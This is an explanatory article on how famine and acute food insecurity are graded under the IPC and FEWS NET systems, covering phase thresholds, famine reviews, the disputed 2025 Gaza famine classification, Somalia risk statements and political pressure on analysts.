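# Machine learning in famine early warning and the politics of classification thresholds

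## How food crises are graded and projected

Famine early warning means estimating, months ahead, where people will run short of food, how badly, and how many. It relies on a common grading scale. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, aid groups and intergovernmental bodies, works with national governments to grade acute food insecurity from Phase 1 (minimal) to Phase 5 (catastrophe or famine). The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) has its own analysts and uses a compatible scale. Donors and aid agencies use the grades to decide where food aid goes, and researchers now train machine-learning models to forecast the grades. Those models learn from past grades, so their forecasts depend on how people assigned them.

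The IPC grew out of work in Somalia, where a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wrote the first manual in 2006. A 2012 revision made the scheme global. IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), which contains the current rules, defines food insecurity as acute when a lack of food threatens lives or livelihoods, whatever the cause and however long it has lasted, so the same scale applies in a drought and a siege. Long-running, structural hunger has a separate scale.

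### The five phases

A phase primarily describes a household. The table summarizes the five descriptions and gives the IPC's cut-offs for three common survey measures.

| Phase | Condition of the household | Food Consumption Score | Household Hunger Scale | Reduced Coping Strategies Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meets food and other essential needs without unusual or unsustainable measures | Acceptable and stable | 0 | 0–3 |
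| 2 Stressed | Eats just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials without strain | Acceptable, but worse than usual | 1 | 4–18 |
| 3 Crisis | Has gaps in its food, or avoids them only by using up essential assets | Borderline | 2–3 | 19 or more |
| 4 Emergency | Has large gaps, or limits them only by emergency measures and selling off assets | Poor | 4 | 19 or more |
| 5 Catastrophe | Has an extreme lack of food even after trying every way of coping | Poor | 5–6 | 19 or more |

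The IPC says urgent action is required from Phase 3 upward, and analysts write "Phase 3+" for everyone in Phase 3 or worse. Phase 3 (Crisis) and Phase 4 (Emergency) can each include both families that are going hungry and families that still eat nearly enough, but only because they have sold their last breeding animal or eaten the seed for next season.

The three measures come from interviews with households:

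- The Food Consumption Score records on how many of the past seven days a household ate from each of nine food groups, and gives more weight to the more nutritious ones.
- The Reduced Coping Strategies Index records how often in the past seven days a household resorted to five food-related ways of getting by.
- The Household Hunger Scale records whether a household had trouble getting food at all in the past 30 days.

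Two of the three indicators cannot distinguish between the most severe phases. A coping index of 19 or more is compatible with Phase 3, 4 or 5, and a poor consumption score with Phase 4 or 5. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, an analysis of nearly 10,000 IPC area assessments, found that the indicators often point to a wide range of phases for the same place at the same time. They disagree partly because they measure different things. A household that sells its tools to buy food will score well on diet and badly on livelihoods. Another reason is that some measures register less hardship in long crises, because people with nothing left to sell stop reporting sales.

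### From households to areas

Maps of food crises give each area, often about the size of a district, a phase from 1 to 5, with 5 the most severe. An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20% of its people are in or beyond.

Take an invented district of 100,000 people:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in this phase | 37% | 28% | 18% | 14% | 3% |
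| Share in this phase or worse | 100% | 63% | 35% | 17% | 3% |

In the second row, the first figure from the right to reach 20% is the 35% under Phase 3, so the district is in Phase 3, although only 18% of its people are in that phase itself. If 3,000 people slid from Phase 3 (Crisis) to Phase 4 (Emergency), the share in Phase 4 or worse would become 20% and the whole district would move to Phase 4, while the number of people in Phase 3 or worse would stay at 35,000. If instead 16,000 of those 35,000 recovered to Phase 2, the district would drop to Phase 2 on the map with 19,000 people still in crisis or worse. The IPC normally publishes a population table alongside the map because a reader who has only the map can badly misjudge how many people need help.

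Phase 5 is called Catastrophe for households and Famine for areas because the two are graded by different criteria. An area is classified as Famine only if it also meets thresholds for acute malnutrition and deaths and passes a special review, so households can be starving and in Catastrophe in an area that has not been classified as Famine.

### How an IPC analysis works

A technical working group runs the process in each country. Its members are specialists from government, UN agencies, aid groups and sometimes universities. The government hosts and chairs the group where feasible, and another IPC partner supplies a co-chair. These groups meet two to four times a year. One cycle usually takes one to three months, most of which is spent preparing for a workshop of about a week.

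The IPC relies entirely on data collected by others. Before the workshop, the group gathers household and nutrition surveys, market prices, rainfall estimates, harvest figures and reports of conflict. Analysts score each item on how sound its method is and how well it reflects current conditions. To classify an area, they need at least one reasonably reliable measurement of food consumption or livelihoods, plus four other pieces of evidence. If they have only this minimum, they may map the area's classification but may not publish population figures.

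The standard for surveys is modest, because the places that matter most are hard to survey. To get the best rating, a survey of the usual multi-stage design needs at least 25 clusters (villages or neighbourhoods from which the surveyors draw households), but the IPC will accept five clusters and 90 households as "limited" evidence. It derived the 90 from the usual sample-size formula, n ≥ d·Z²·P(1−P)/D², where P is the expected share of households (20%, after the area rule), Z is 1.65 for 90% confidence, d is 1.5 to allow for clustering, and D is the margin of error, 8.5 percentage points. If such a survey finds 20% of households in crisis, the true share could easily be 12%, which would put the area in Phase 2, or 28%, which would put it in Phase 3. The IPC acknowledges this imprecision, so it requires several pieces of evidence.

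At the workshop, the analysts combine the indicators without a formula, using what the IPC calls "convergence of evidence". They compare each indicator with the cut-offs, consider what it means locally, give more weight to reliable evidence, and agree on one distribution of the population across the phases. They can use malnutrition and death rates to support or question a grade below Famine, but may not base the grade mainly on them, since disease or violence can raise both without any shortage of food.

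An analysis of Tete, Mozambique, in 2016 shows how much judgement can affect a classification. The survey found that 44% of households had a poor Food Consumption Score, which would put the area in at least Phase 4 on the cut-offs alone. The team noted that 13% had scored poorly even in a normal year, and that a household eating cereals and vegetables every day but nothing else, a common diet there in the lean season, still gets a poor score. Only a third of households were using crisis or emergency coping measures, fewer than 10% were using emergency ones, and none of the background evidence suggested Phase 4. The team classified the area as Phase 3. That seems reasonable, but another team might have given the 44% more weight.

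Analysts estimate population figures in the same way. In a worked example in the IPC manual, the Hunger Scale puts 18% of households in Phase 5, while a survey of livelihood coping puts none there. The final table puts the figure at 5%, based partly on relief workers' accounts of one displaced group, which makes up 5–10% of the population and whose livelihoods have collapsed. The same table puts 20% in Phase 4 (Emergency), so the area is classified as Phase 4, with a quarter of its people in that phase or worse.

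The group agrees beforehand whether consensus will mean unanimity or a majority. An organisation that dissents can have its view documented, and it can ask for an external quality review if the dispute is over Phase 4. Before publication, the IPC recommends that the analysts vet one another's provisional grades and that the group then present the results to key decision-makers, partly so that they feel ownership of the findings. The group may reopen the analysis after this presentation if the evidence supports doing so. It then publishes a report with the map and the population table. The debate takes place in private, as *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* points out, and outsiders see the outcome and a written justification.

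The workshop usually produces a projection as well as an assessment of current conditions. For the projection, the analysts write down assumptions about rain, prices, conflict and other shocks, estimate how these would affect households' food and income, and grade the most likely result. A grade can cover a few weeks to a year.

Both products include the effects of aid. A family that is in Phase 2 only because it receives rations counts as Phase 2, so the Phase 3+ figure leaves out some people who would be in crisis if deliveries stopped. Projections include aid that agencies have planned and are likely to fund and deliver, so they do not estimate what would happen without it.

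### FEWS NET's scenarios

FEWS NET is a member of the IPC partnership and uses the same phases, but it assigns them by a different method. FEWS NET's *Scenario Development for Food Security Early Warning* (2018) explains that decision-makers need many months to plan, but nobody can predict food security definitively that far ahead. FEWS NET therefore builds one "most likely" scenario and grades that.

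The analysts start with current conditions and state specific assumptions about the shocks and other factors that matter in the area. They assess how each would affect poor households' sources of food and income, and how governments, aid agencies and others are likely to respond. They then estimate the outcome, assign a phase, and list events with a credible chance of changing the result. FEWS NET (2018) applied the method to the eight months ahead in its regular Outlook reports. It argues that the structure reduces dependence on expert judgement, though experts still choose the assumptions and decide which scenario is most likely.

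On paper this is close to how an IPC working group makes a projection. The larger difference is that FEWS NET does not need other agencies to agree. The IPC lets an organisation that follows its protocols without multi-agency consensus call the result "IPC-compatible", provided that the organisation takes sole responsibility. In a standard note beside its maps of Mozambique, FEWS NET (2022) states that the grades do not necessarily reflect the consensus of national partners. FEWS NET can therefore publish a grade that the country's government has not endorsed. However, the national working group can ask for an external review if it has concerns about a Phase 4 classification, and a finding of Famine still has to go through the special review.

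The two systems also publish at different frequencies, which matters for procedures built on one of them. HeiGIT's *Food insecurity projections for anticipatory action*, written after FEWS NET's temporary shutdown in 2025, cautions that replacing one source with the other can disrupt established triggers and change the timing of early aid.

### Who uses the grades, and where things stand in late 2026

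As of 2023, governments, UN agencies and aid groups used IPC grades to direct about $6 billion of humanitarian aid a year. The figures also go into funding appeals and response plans, and parties have submitted them as evidence to the International Court of Justice. Projections are also used in anticipatory action, which means releasing aid based on a forecast. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* calls them a central component of many such schemes, particularly for drought, because a rainfall index cannot fully capture how a dry season affects people's livelihoods.

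Famine gets most of the attention, but analysts found it in only two of more than 10,000 area assessments between 2017 and 2023. They usually have to decide whether a district is in Phase 2, 3 or 4.

The most recent worldwide count, in the 2026 Global Report on Food Crises, an annual compilation by UN agencies, the European Union and partners, is that 266 million people in 47 countries faced high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025, meaning Phase 3 or above or the equivalent, according to UN Geneva's *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries* (2026). That was 22.9% of the population analysed. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) reports that famine was confirmed in parts of Gaza and Sudan during the year. The Global Food Security Cluster's *The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises* (2026) puts the number of people in Phase 5 at about 1.4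 million, up from some 155,000 in 2016.

The total is lower than the previous year's, mostly because data are missing. Eighteen countries and territories had no comparable figures for 2025, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). Three of them, Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, together had more than 27 million people in need of urgent help in 2024.

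The main source for late 2026 is FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots as conflict continues to drive risk*, a joint warning with the World Food Programme dated 27 November. The agencies list 16 hotspots where they expect hunger to worsen significantly by May 2027, up from 13 in June. They report that 13 areas of North Darfur and South Kordofan in Sudan are at risk of famine through January 2027, meaning that famine could occur there in a reasonable worst case. In two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, acute malnutrition has already passed the famine threshold. Four counties in South Sudan's Upper Nile and Jonglei states are also listed as at risk of famine, but the latest analysis there extended only to July 2026. The agencies consider that the risk in Somalia has receded, although displaced people in Baidoa remain in Phase 4.

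Funding for food and nutrition aid in the five worst hotspots fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. Conor Elliott, a senior FAO official quoted in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026), warned that the cuts are also undermining the collection of the data needed to grade food crises.

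## Famine as a classification, a declaration and a warning

Famine is the only IPC grade for which analysts must also conclude that child malnutrition and deaths have each passed a fixed rate. People dispute both the rates and the data behind them. They also use the word "famine" to make several quite different kinds of claim.

### The three thresholds

The IPC manual sets a threshold for each of three outcomes, and an area must reach all of them.

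| Outcome | Threshold for Famine |
|---|---|
| Food deprivation | At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food |
| Acute malnutrition in children under five | At least 30% by weight-for-height, or at least 15% by arm circumference if there are no weight-for-height data |
| Deaths | At least 2 per 10,000 people per day, or at least 4 per 10,000 children under five per day |

Weight-for-height compares a child's weight with that of healthy children of the same height. A child more than two standard deviations below the reference median counts as acutely malnourished. The other measure is mid-upper arm circumference (MUAC), with a cut-off of 12.5 cm. It needs only a tape, so aid workers can use it where a proper survey is impossible. The two methods identify partly different children, and MUAC often identifies fewer, so its famine threshold is lower, at 15% of children. The manual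 requires analysts who apply this threshold to know how the two measures relate in the area and to have at least two other indicators of what is causing the malnutrition.

The death rate covers people who starve or who die of disease because they are malnourished, but not people killed by violence. Ideally, analysts have a survey covering roughly the past 90 days. They can classify a famine in a population as small as 10,000, where the threshold is two deaths a day, or 180 over 90 days. If the death rate for young children meets its threshold but the overall rate does not, analysts can use the children's rate, provided the margin of error around the overall rate includes two deaths per 10,000 people a day.

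An area can far exceed one famine threshold without being in famine. In April 2026, 37.1% of children in the farming and herding communities of Burhakaba, a district in southern Somalia, were acutely malnourished. IPC's *Poor Rains, Rising Prices, Conflict and Flood Risk Drive Alarming Levels of* (2026) reported that the area was at risk of famine but not in famine.

The outcomes also tend to occur in order. People run out of food, then children become acutely malnourished, then deaths rise, so an area that meets all three conditions has been severely short of food for some time. The manual describes action taken after a famine classification as a late response, because many people will already have died.

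### What the different famine statements mean

| Statement | What it means | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Famine with solid evidence | Reliable direct evidence shows that the area has passed all three thresholds | An IPC technical working group or FEWS NET, after a famine review |
| Famine with reasonable evidence | Clear evidence shows that the area has passed two thresholds, and analysts infer that it has probably passed the third | An IPC technical working group or FEWS NET, after a famine review |
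| Projected famine | In the most likely scenario, the area will pass the thresholds during a stated future period | An IPC technical working group or FEWS NET, after a famine review |
| Risk of famine | Famine is not the most likely outcome, but would follow in a worse scenario that has a realistic chance of happening | IPC analysts or FEWS NET |
| Declaration of famine | A public statement that famine exists | Usually a government or an international agency |

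"Reasonable evidence" describes how much analysts know and does not mean a milder famine. The category dates from the 2019 edition of the manual, which called it "Famine Likely". The World Food Programme presented it at the time as a way to reach conclusions in conflicts where aid workers have little or no access. Four areas of Pibor county in South Sudan received this classification in 2020, and the IPC adopted the present name in 2022. As with any famine classification, the manual calls for immediate, large-scale action, but here it also asks agencies to collect more data urgently.

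A projection and a risk statement both concern the future, but they differ in how likely the famine is. IPC (2024) stresses that a risk of famine is not a classification and tells analysts not to attach population figures to it. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) sorts scenarios into five levels of likelihood, from very low to very high. FEWS NET issues a risk statement when the scenario leading to famine has a "moderate" likelihood, and projects famine when the likelihood is high or very high. The document does not give percentages for these levels, and analysts rely on field information, forecasts and past trends to distinguish a low likelihood from a moderate one.

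Strictly speaking, the IPC never declares a famine. It runs the analysis, and governments or agencies make the announcement. In practice people use "declare" for both, and FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* itself uses the word for a finding that famine is happening now. A declaration has no thresholds of its own and adds nothing to the evidence. (Whether it brings in more money is a separate question.)

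### How a famine review works

The review required before anyone publishes a famine classification has four steps.

1. **Someone triggers it.** This may be a technical working group that has concluded that an area is in famine, or one whose members cannot agree. One of the IPC's partner organisations can also request a review, and so can its Global Support Unit, the small central staff hosted by FAO.
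2. **A preparation team screens the analysis.** The Global Support Unit leads the team, which includes experts from partner organisations who did not work on the analysis. They check whether the analysts followed the rules and list the points that need attention.
3. **The Famine Review Committee examines the evidence.** The committee consists of four to six independent specialists in food security and nutrition. They go through the data on each of the three outcomes, may ask the analysts for more, and decide whether the classification is "plausible".
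4. **The committee reports.** Its conclusions go to the working group, the IPC's steering committee and the national government. The working group can then adjust its analysis, and the IPC publishes both reports.

The process usually takes two to three weeks. The committee collects no data, so it cannot make up for a missing survey. In August 2025 it was independent of the team whose work it was checking, although much less independent of the IPC itself. Its members are outside academics and consultants, but two senior IPC staff co-chaired it, and one member, Nicholas Haan, had led the writing of the first IPC manual.

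### Gaza in 2024

According to the UN (2024), the committee found a risk of famine in Gaza in December 2023, and in March 2024 it confirmed a projection that famine was imminent in the two northern governorates.

FEWS NET had no staff on the ground in Gaza, but its *Gaza Strip Targeted Analysis (May 31, 2024)* (2024) concluded that famine was possibly under way in the north. For April, it proposed a classification of famine with reasonable evidence. On 4 June, the IPC Famine Review Committee's *FEWS NET IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024) rejected that classification as not plausible because the supporting evidence was uncertain and did not converge.

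Much of the disagreement was about how much food had come in. According to figures quoted by Fox News, FEWS NET estimated that the food available in April covered 59–63% of the calories people needed, while the committee put the figure at 75–109% if commercial and privately contracted deliveries were included, and at 157% on a higher estimate. Estimates ranging from serious shortage to surplus could hardly support a finding of famine.

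It could not rule one out either. The World Peace Foundation (2024), a research institute at Tufts University, quotes the committee's conclusion that it was "unable to make a determination" about whether northern Gaza had passed the thresholds. A later review that month used new data and was more definite. In it, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) accepted a classification of Phase 4 (Emergency) for all areas from May to mid-June, and found that the evidence did not indicate a famine. (FEWS NET issued another alert about northern Gaza in December 2024, and then withdrew it.)

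### The August 2025 classification

The IPC Famine Review Committee began its fifth review of Gaza on 4 August 2025. On 22 August, its *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) reported famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The results differed for the other governorates.

| Governorate | Households reporting very severe hunger in July | Children acutely malnourished by MUAC | Conclusion for 1 July to 15 August |
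|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 28% | Too little evidence | Not classified |
| Gaza | 36% | Above 15% | Famine, reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 33% | 9% | Phase 4 |
| Khan Younis | 22% | Below 15% | Phase 4 |

In this survey, more than 20% of households in every governorate had hunger severe enough to indicate Phase 5, so malnutrition accounted for the difference in classification. The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate, but had too little evidence on the people there to classify the area. A reader who saw only the classifications might think North Gaza was better off than its neighbour.

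The committee fitted an exponential curve to three months of MUAC results from Gaza Governorate. The share of malnourished children appeared to be doubling about every four weeks. If that continued, more than half of all children would be malnourished by the end of September. The committee also accepted projections of famine in Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis for the second half of August and September.

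There was much less evidence on deaths. No survey covered the six weeks in which malnutrition had risen fastest. By 15 August, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition or starvation, and was recording about six a day. The committee argued that this was a fraction of the total, because people were dying at home and because the death of a malnourished person from an infection or an unhealed wound is often recorded under that cause. Earlier surveys had also found that the ministry was undercounting deaths in general. Based on this evidence, the rise in malnutrition and the collapse of health care, the committee inferred that Gaza Governorate had passed the mortality threshold.

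The original analysis team had gone only as far as putting the governorate in "at least" Phase 4, and it could not reach a conclusion on deaths. The committee is supposed to check other people's classifications, but here it made the decisive judgment itself.

### The objections and the replies

COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published Israel's main critique, *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), in September. COGAT is the Israeli defence body that controls the movement of goods into Gaza, so it has a stake in the dispute, as the IPC Famine Review Committee does in defending its own work. On 30 August the committee had replied briefly to earlier criticism, and in December it replied at more length in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025).

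In *UN-Backed Famine Watchdog Quietly Changed Standards, Easing Way To Declare Famine*, the US news site Washington Free Beacon accused the IPC of changing its rules. It pointed out that the manual requires weight-for-height data for a famine classification and that the IPC's fact sheet does not mention MUAC. That is correct for famine with solid evidence. But the rule allowing MUAC, though obscure, was not new. The 2021 manual already allowed the 15% MUAC threshold for what it then called Famine Likely, and FEWS NET (2025) notes that analysts had used MUAC to classify famine in South Sudan.

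A stronger objection is that 15% may be the wrong MUAC threshold for Gaza. The committee had no local data comparing malnutrition rates by MUAC and by weight-for-height, so it used nine nutrition surveys from elsewhere in the Middle East. In those surveys, the median rate by weight-for-height was 1.9 times the median rate by MUAC. Dividing the 30% weight-for-height threshold by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the manual's 15%. Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3 from the same research, which gives 23%.

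The committee replied that several legitimate ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different results. It stood by 1.9 but did not say what the other methods would give. It also pointed out that it had used 15% in all five of its reviews, four of which had not led to a Phase 5 classification for malnutrition. That is good evidence that the committee did not pick the threshold to get a famine classification in August, though it does not show that the threshold is right.

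The difference matters because an IPC alert in late July put Gaza City's rate at 16.5%, not far above 15%. If the rate was really doubling every four weeks, it would have reached 23% in about two weeks, and Gaza City would soon have passed Israel's threshold too. If it was not rising, whether Gaza City passed the threshold depends on whether the threshold is 15% or 23%.

Israel says malnutrition was not rising. The annex to the committee's report listed July measurements of about 7,500 children, which showed no increase between the first and second half of the month. The Nutrition Cluster, which coordinates the agencies that treat malnutrition, had published a fuller set of more than 15,700 children, with an average malnutrition rate of 12.2%. Israel says the committee explained on 30 August that it had used another dataset, which it received on 12 August. Israel alleges that this dataset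 presented simple averages as age-weighted, included samples that the Cluster had excluded for poor quality, and changed the dates of the largest sample in a way that exaggerated the rise.

In December, the committee said that figures extracted on different dates differ slightly because the Cluster updates its database almost daily. The committee had also asked for data by half-month, while the Cluster normally reports whole months. It maintained that these differences had no significant effect on the results. The updates and the different reporting periods explain why two datasets might disagree, and a monthly average of 12.2% could hide a steep rise within the month. But in its December statement the committee did not answer the specific charges about weighting, restored samples and dates. Publishing an annex that did not match the charts was a bad mistake in a report of this importance.

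Israel argues that the children measured were not representative, because many were measured at clinics and feeding programmes, which attract malnourished children. The committee agrees that this can happen, but believes that other biases outweighed it and made the malnutrition figures too low. Screening is usually meant to find new cases, so it leaves out children already in treatment, and many of the children measured were receiving supplementary food that others were not. For areas with little humanitarian access, the manual allows data from clinics and food distribution points, provided that analysts account for the bias and also use evidence from community screening. A random survey would have settled the question. Aid agencies had planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but the fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

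Israel says that two surveys in July measured extreme hunger, one finding 36% and the other 12%, which is below the famine threshold. The committee relied mainly on the survey with the higher figure. Its report recommended checking that different organisations' Arabic versions of the hunger questions were consistent, so it evidently suspected a problem with the questionnaires. Such a problem would not show which survey was wrong, but the committee could also cite very poor diets and people begging and scavenging for food.

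Israel calculates that a famine in Gaza City alone would have meant about 100–200 deaths from malnutrition every day, which is the threshold of 2 per 10,000 applied to a population of between 500,000 and a million. The ministry was reporting about six a day for the whole Strip. Even if all six had been in Gaza City, the true number would have had to be at least 17 times the reported figure to reach the threshold. Deaths were certainly undercounted, for the reasons the committee gave, but the committee did not estimate by how much. Its December statement discusses MUAC at length but does not return to the undercounted deaths.

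The classification therefore depends heavily on the trend in malnutrition, since the committee used that trend to infer deaths. If malnutrition was rising as fast as the committee found, it was reasonable to expect a sharp rise in deaths, though the size of the rise was still a guess. If the rate was flat at around 12%, the area had not passed the malnutrition threshold, and there was little reason to think it had passed the mortality threshold.

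### What the IPC said in December 2025

On 19 December 2025, after a ceasefire in October and an increase in supplies, the IPC published a new analysis of Gaza. "No areas are classified in Famine," it wrote, as quoted in *Famine over in Gaza, situation still 'critical'* (Inayatullah, 2025). This wording describes conditions in December and does not support some commentators' claim that the analysis retracted the August finding. FAO, UNICEF, WFP and WHO (2025) likewise said that no area was "currently" in famine, and attributed the change to the ceasefire and better access.

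On the same day, the committee reaffirmed that famine conditions had existed in Gaza Governorate from July to mid-August, and said that every classification and projection since December 2023 stood as published. The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises still counts the famine as confirmed, according to PreventionWeb.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a critical think tank in Washington, headlined its summary *Global Hunger Monitor Confirms No Famine in Gaza as Israel Touts Increase* (2025). Someone who read only the headline could conclude that there had never been a famine, although the text explains that the finding followed an increase in aid. Critics can still argue that the August classification was wrong, but they cannot cite the December update as an admission of error.

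### Baidoa and the meaning of "risk"

Somalia provides a clearer example of a warning that stops short of a projection. On 23 September 2026, FSNAU's *A New Risk of Famine Arises as Flooding from El Niño Exacerbates* announced a risk of famine among displaced people in the city of Baidoa from October to December. FSNAU is the FAO unit in Somalia where the IPC began.

In the announcement's most likely scenario, El Niño would bring heavy rain and flooding, and close to 26,000 of Baidoa's displaced people would be in Phase 5 (Catastrophe), but the settlements as a whole would not reach famine. The risk statement concerned a worse scenario, in which flooding and displacement were more severe than expected, especially if aid remained too small to cover people's food shortages. Food aid was planned for less than 0.5% of Somalia's population in those months.

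By late November, FAO and the World Food Programme judged that the risk had receded. This does not show that the September statement was wrong. The statement claimed that the worse scenario had a realistic chance of happening, and that famine would probably follow if it did. If severe flooding had occurred without enough aid and no famine had followed, that would have been evidence against the second claim. The first is very hard to test on a single case, particularly when "realistic" is not given a probability.

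Risk statements also expire. FEWS NET issues them for at most eight months and reassesses them at least every four. For example, it warned of a risk of famine in parts of southern Somalia from June to September if poor rains led to crop failure. FEWS NET (2026) later reported that this "did not materialize" because the harvest, though well below average, still gave people some grain. In the same update, it shifted its concern to the floods expected late in the year and named new areas, including the settlements in Baidoa.

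In Burhakaba, the share of acutely malnourished children fell from 37.1% in April to 22.6% in August. FSNAU attributes most of the improvement to more health and nutrition aid and to better food security. The agencies' response to the danger may be part of the reason the famine did not happen there.

### One death rate for every population

Critics of the Gaza classification mostly accept the famine thresholds and argue that the data did not reach them. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Ingrid de Zwarte, Alex de Waal and L.H. Lumey argued instead that the mortality threshold itself can hide mass starvation. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses to global* quotes Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as saying that the IPC's mortality thresholds "were developed for rural African settings, not middle-income urban populations". Mass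 starvation could continue in a city for a long time without the death rate reaching 2 per 10,000 per day, so official recognition would come only at an advanced stage.

Using a single death-rate threshold is a problem because populations have very different death rates in normal times. In an invented district with a young population and decent health care, 0.1 people per 10,000 might normally die each day. In a poor district with little health care, the figure might be 0.5. To reach the threshold of 2, the death rate would have to rise twentyfold in the first district and fourfold in the second.

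Most people would call the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, studied by both De Zwarte and Lumey, a famine. It is usually estimated to have killed around 20,000 of the roughly 4.5 million people in the western Netherlands. Spread over six months, that is about 0.25 extra deaths per 10,000 people per day. The normal Dutch death rate was also around 0.25, so the famine roughly doubled it, to 0.5. The rate was higher in the worst months and in the big cities, but it would have had to be four times this average to meet the IPC threshold of 2. The separate threshold for young children would probably not have made much difference, because many of the dead were elderly.

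Gaza raises the same difficulty. One household survey cited by the committee found about 1 death per 10,000 people per day between October 2023 and January 2025. This was many times the pre-war rate but half the famine threshold, and it included violent deaths, which the IPC does not count.

The case for a universal threshold is nevertheless good. The IPC manual argues that decision-makers need to compare places within and across countries, and that early warnings can go unheeded without a shared way of describing crises. Donors with limited money have to choose between, say, Sudan and Gaza, and they need "famine" to mean the same thing in both.

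A threshold based on relative increases would also be unfair to poorer populations, which have higher death rates in normal times. If the IPC recognised famine whenever the death rate doubled, a district of 100,000 people with a normal rate of 0.1 deaths per 10,000 a day would qualify with one extra death a day, while a district of the same size with a normal rate of 0.5 would need five.

A relative threshold would also require a reliable figure for normal mortality, and in many of the places most at risk nobody has one. A government that wanted to avoid a famine classification could then dispute the baseline as well as the current death rate.

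The IPC's answer to the charge of lateness is that nobody should wait for famine before acting. Its manual calls for urgent action to save lives in Phase 4, and allows analysts to project a famine before any threshold is crossed. This answer is sound if governments and donors do act at Phase 4. If they wait for the word "famine", the critics are right that some populations will have to suffer far more than others, relative to normal, before anyone uses it. The IPC could keep the universal threshold and also report the increase over normal mortality where a reliable baseline exists. That would have shown how severe a case like the Dutch one was without changing what counts as famine elsewhere.

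## How governments and donors press on a classification

A famine classification can bring in money, and it can embarrass whoever was supposed to prevent the famine. Maxwell and Hailey note in *Evidence, analysis and the politics of declaring famine* that funding for the UN's Somalia appeal doubled within days of the famine declaration in 2011, although everyone already knew the country was in a severe crisis. Support for north-east Nigeria also more than doubled after analysts reported that famine had probably occurred there. In South Sudan, a declaration shifted money within the country but left total funding unchanged.

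Governments have long feared the embarrassment of famine. *Analysing Famine* (Maxwell and Hailey, 2021) recounts that Ethiopia's rulers hid the famine of 1984–85 because it coincided with celebrations of the tenth anniversary of Emperor Haile Selassie's overthrow. An earlier famine had triggered the emperor's fall, so they knew that news of famine could bring down a government.

### Pressure and technical dispute

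Political pressure on a classification is an attempt to change, delay or suppress it by means other than evidence, such as refusing a travel permit or threatening someone's job. In a technical dispute, by contrast, someone argues that the data or method is wrong, and the analysts are free to reject the argument.

This definition leaves out motive, which outsiders can rarely establish. Israel had an obvious interest in overturning the Gaza classification of August 2025, but its complaint about how the committee had weighted the malnutrition data was technical, and anyone with the data could check it. An official who sincerely believes there is no famine still applies pressure if he has the analysts expelled.

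In practice the two are often hard to separate, because people who want a particular result can demand stricter evidence for the opposite one. In one working group that Maxwell and Hailey studied, members rejected detailed field notes from a place where a random survey was impossible, but accepted an anecdote about a colleague who had driven through the district a month earlier and seen no crisis.

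### Maxwell and Hailey's six countries

Most of what researchers know about these pressures comes from Maxwell and Hailey, who spent three years comparing Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. All but Kenya had recently been in or near famine. For each country, they reviewed the available documents and interviewed people from governments, donors, UN agencies and aid groups, for a total of 339 interviewees. They asked which data were missing, what had constrained the surveys and the analysis, and how analysts coped with interference.

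They found political interference in all six countries and self-censorship by analysts in four. The worst examples came from South Sudan. Interviews can show how people exert pressure, but they are a poor way to measure how often it changes a grade, since nobody has an independent record of what the grade should have been. Both authors sat on the Famine Review Committee, so they knew the system from the inside and had a stake in it.

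### Blocking surveys

Whoever controls a territory can usually decide whether surveyors enter it. Maxwell and Hailey describe officials who delayed permits, intimidated field teams or sent minders with them. Data on deaths were the most sensitive, because everyone involved understood that nobody could make a finding of famine without them. In South Sudan, the authorities prevented teams from collecting these data. In Nigeria, some people insisted on collecting them too quickly for the results to be reliable.

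Blocking a mortality survey is less effective than it used to be, because analysts can now infer the death rate and classify a famine with reasonable evidence. An authority can still prevent a classification by also blocking nutrition surveys.

When an official refuses access because of danger, outsiders often cannot tell whether that is the real reason. A delay may have the same effect as a refusal, because the workshop then goes ahead without data from the places where conditions are probably worst. Some working groups colour such areas grey on the map to show that they have not analysed them. Others give them the same phase as neighbouring areas, which can make a besieged district look no worse than an accessible one.

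### Controlling the working group

Almost everyone Maxwell and Hailey interviewed agreed that governments should lead the analysis. It is their country, and the IPC is meant partly to build their capacity. But a government that leads the analysis while fighting a war that causes hunger is judging the results of its own conduct. In South Sudan, government-led processes expelled groups from the analysis and reversed or suppressed whole analyses. Maxwell and Hailey also report, without naming the countries, that officials who had worked on a famine declaration lost their government jobs. Foreign analysts faced threats of expulsion, and at least one was attacked.

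In all six countries, some participants from outside government also dominated the discussion, using their agency's power or their own reputation to push the group towards a result that the evidence did not support. Analysts also postponed data collection or avoided sensitive areas, because they would need permits and funding again the next year and had to consider their own safety.

One result is what Maxwell and Hailey call the "Goldilocks" solution, a set of figures that every party can accept. In an invented example, a district has 10% of its people in Phase 1, 15% in Phase 2, 30% in Phase 3, 45% in Phase 4 and nobody in Phase 5. The share rises with each phase through Phase 4, then drops to zero. The district looks bad enough to keep aid flowing, and nobody has to discuss famine. Maxwell and Hailey found several dozen such distributions in South Sudan over several years, and the same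 pattern in nearly half the Yemeni districts that analysts examined for famine risk in 2018.

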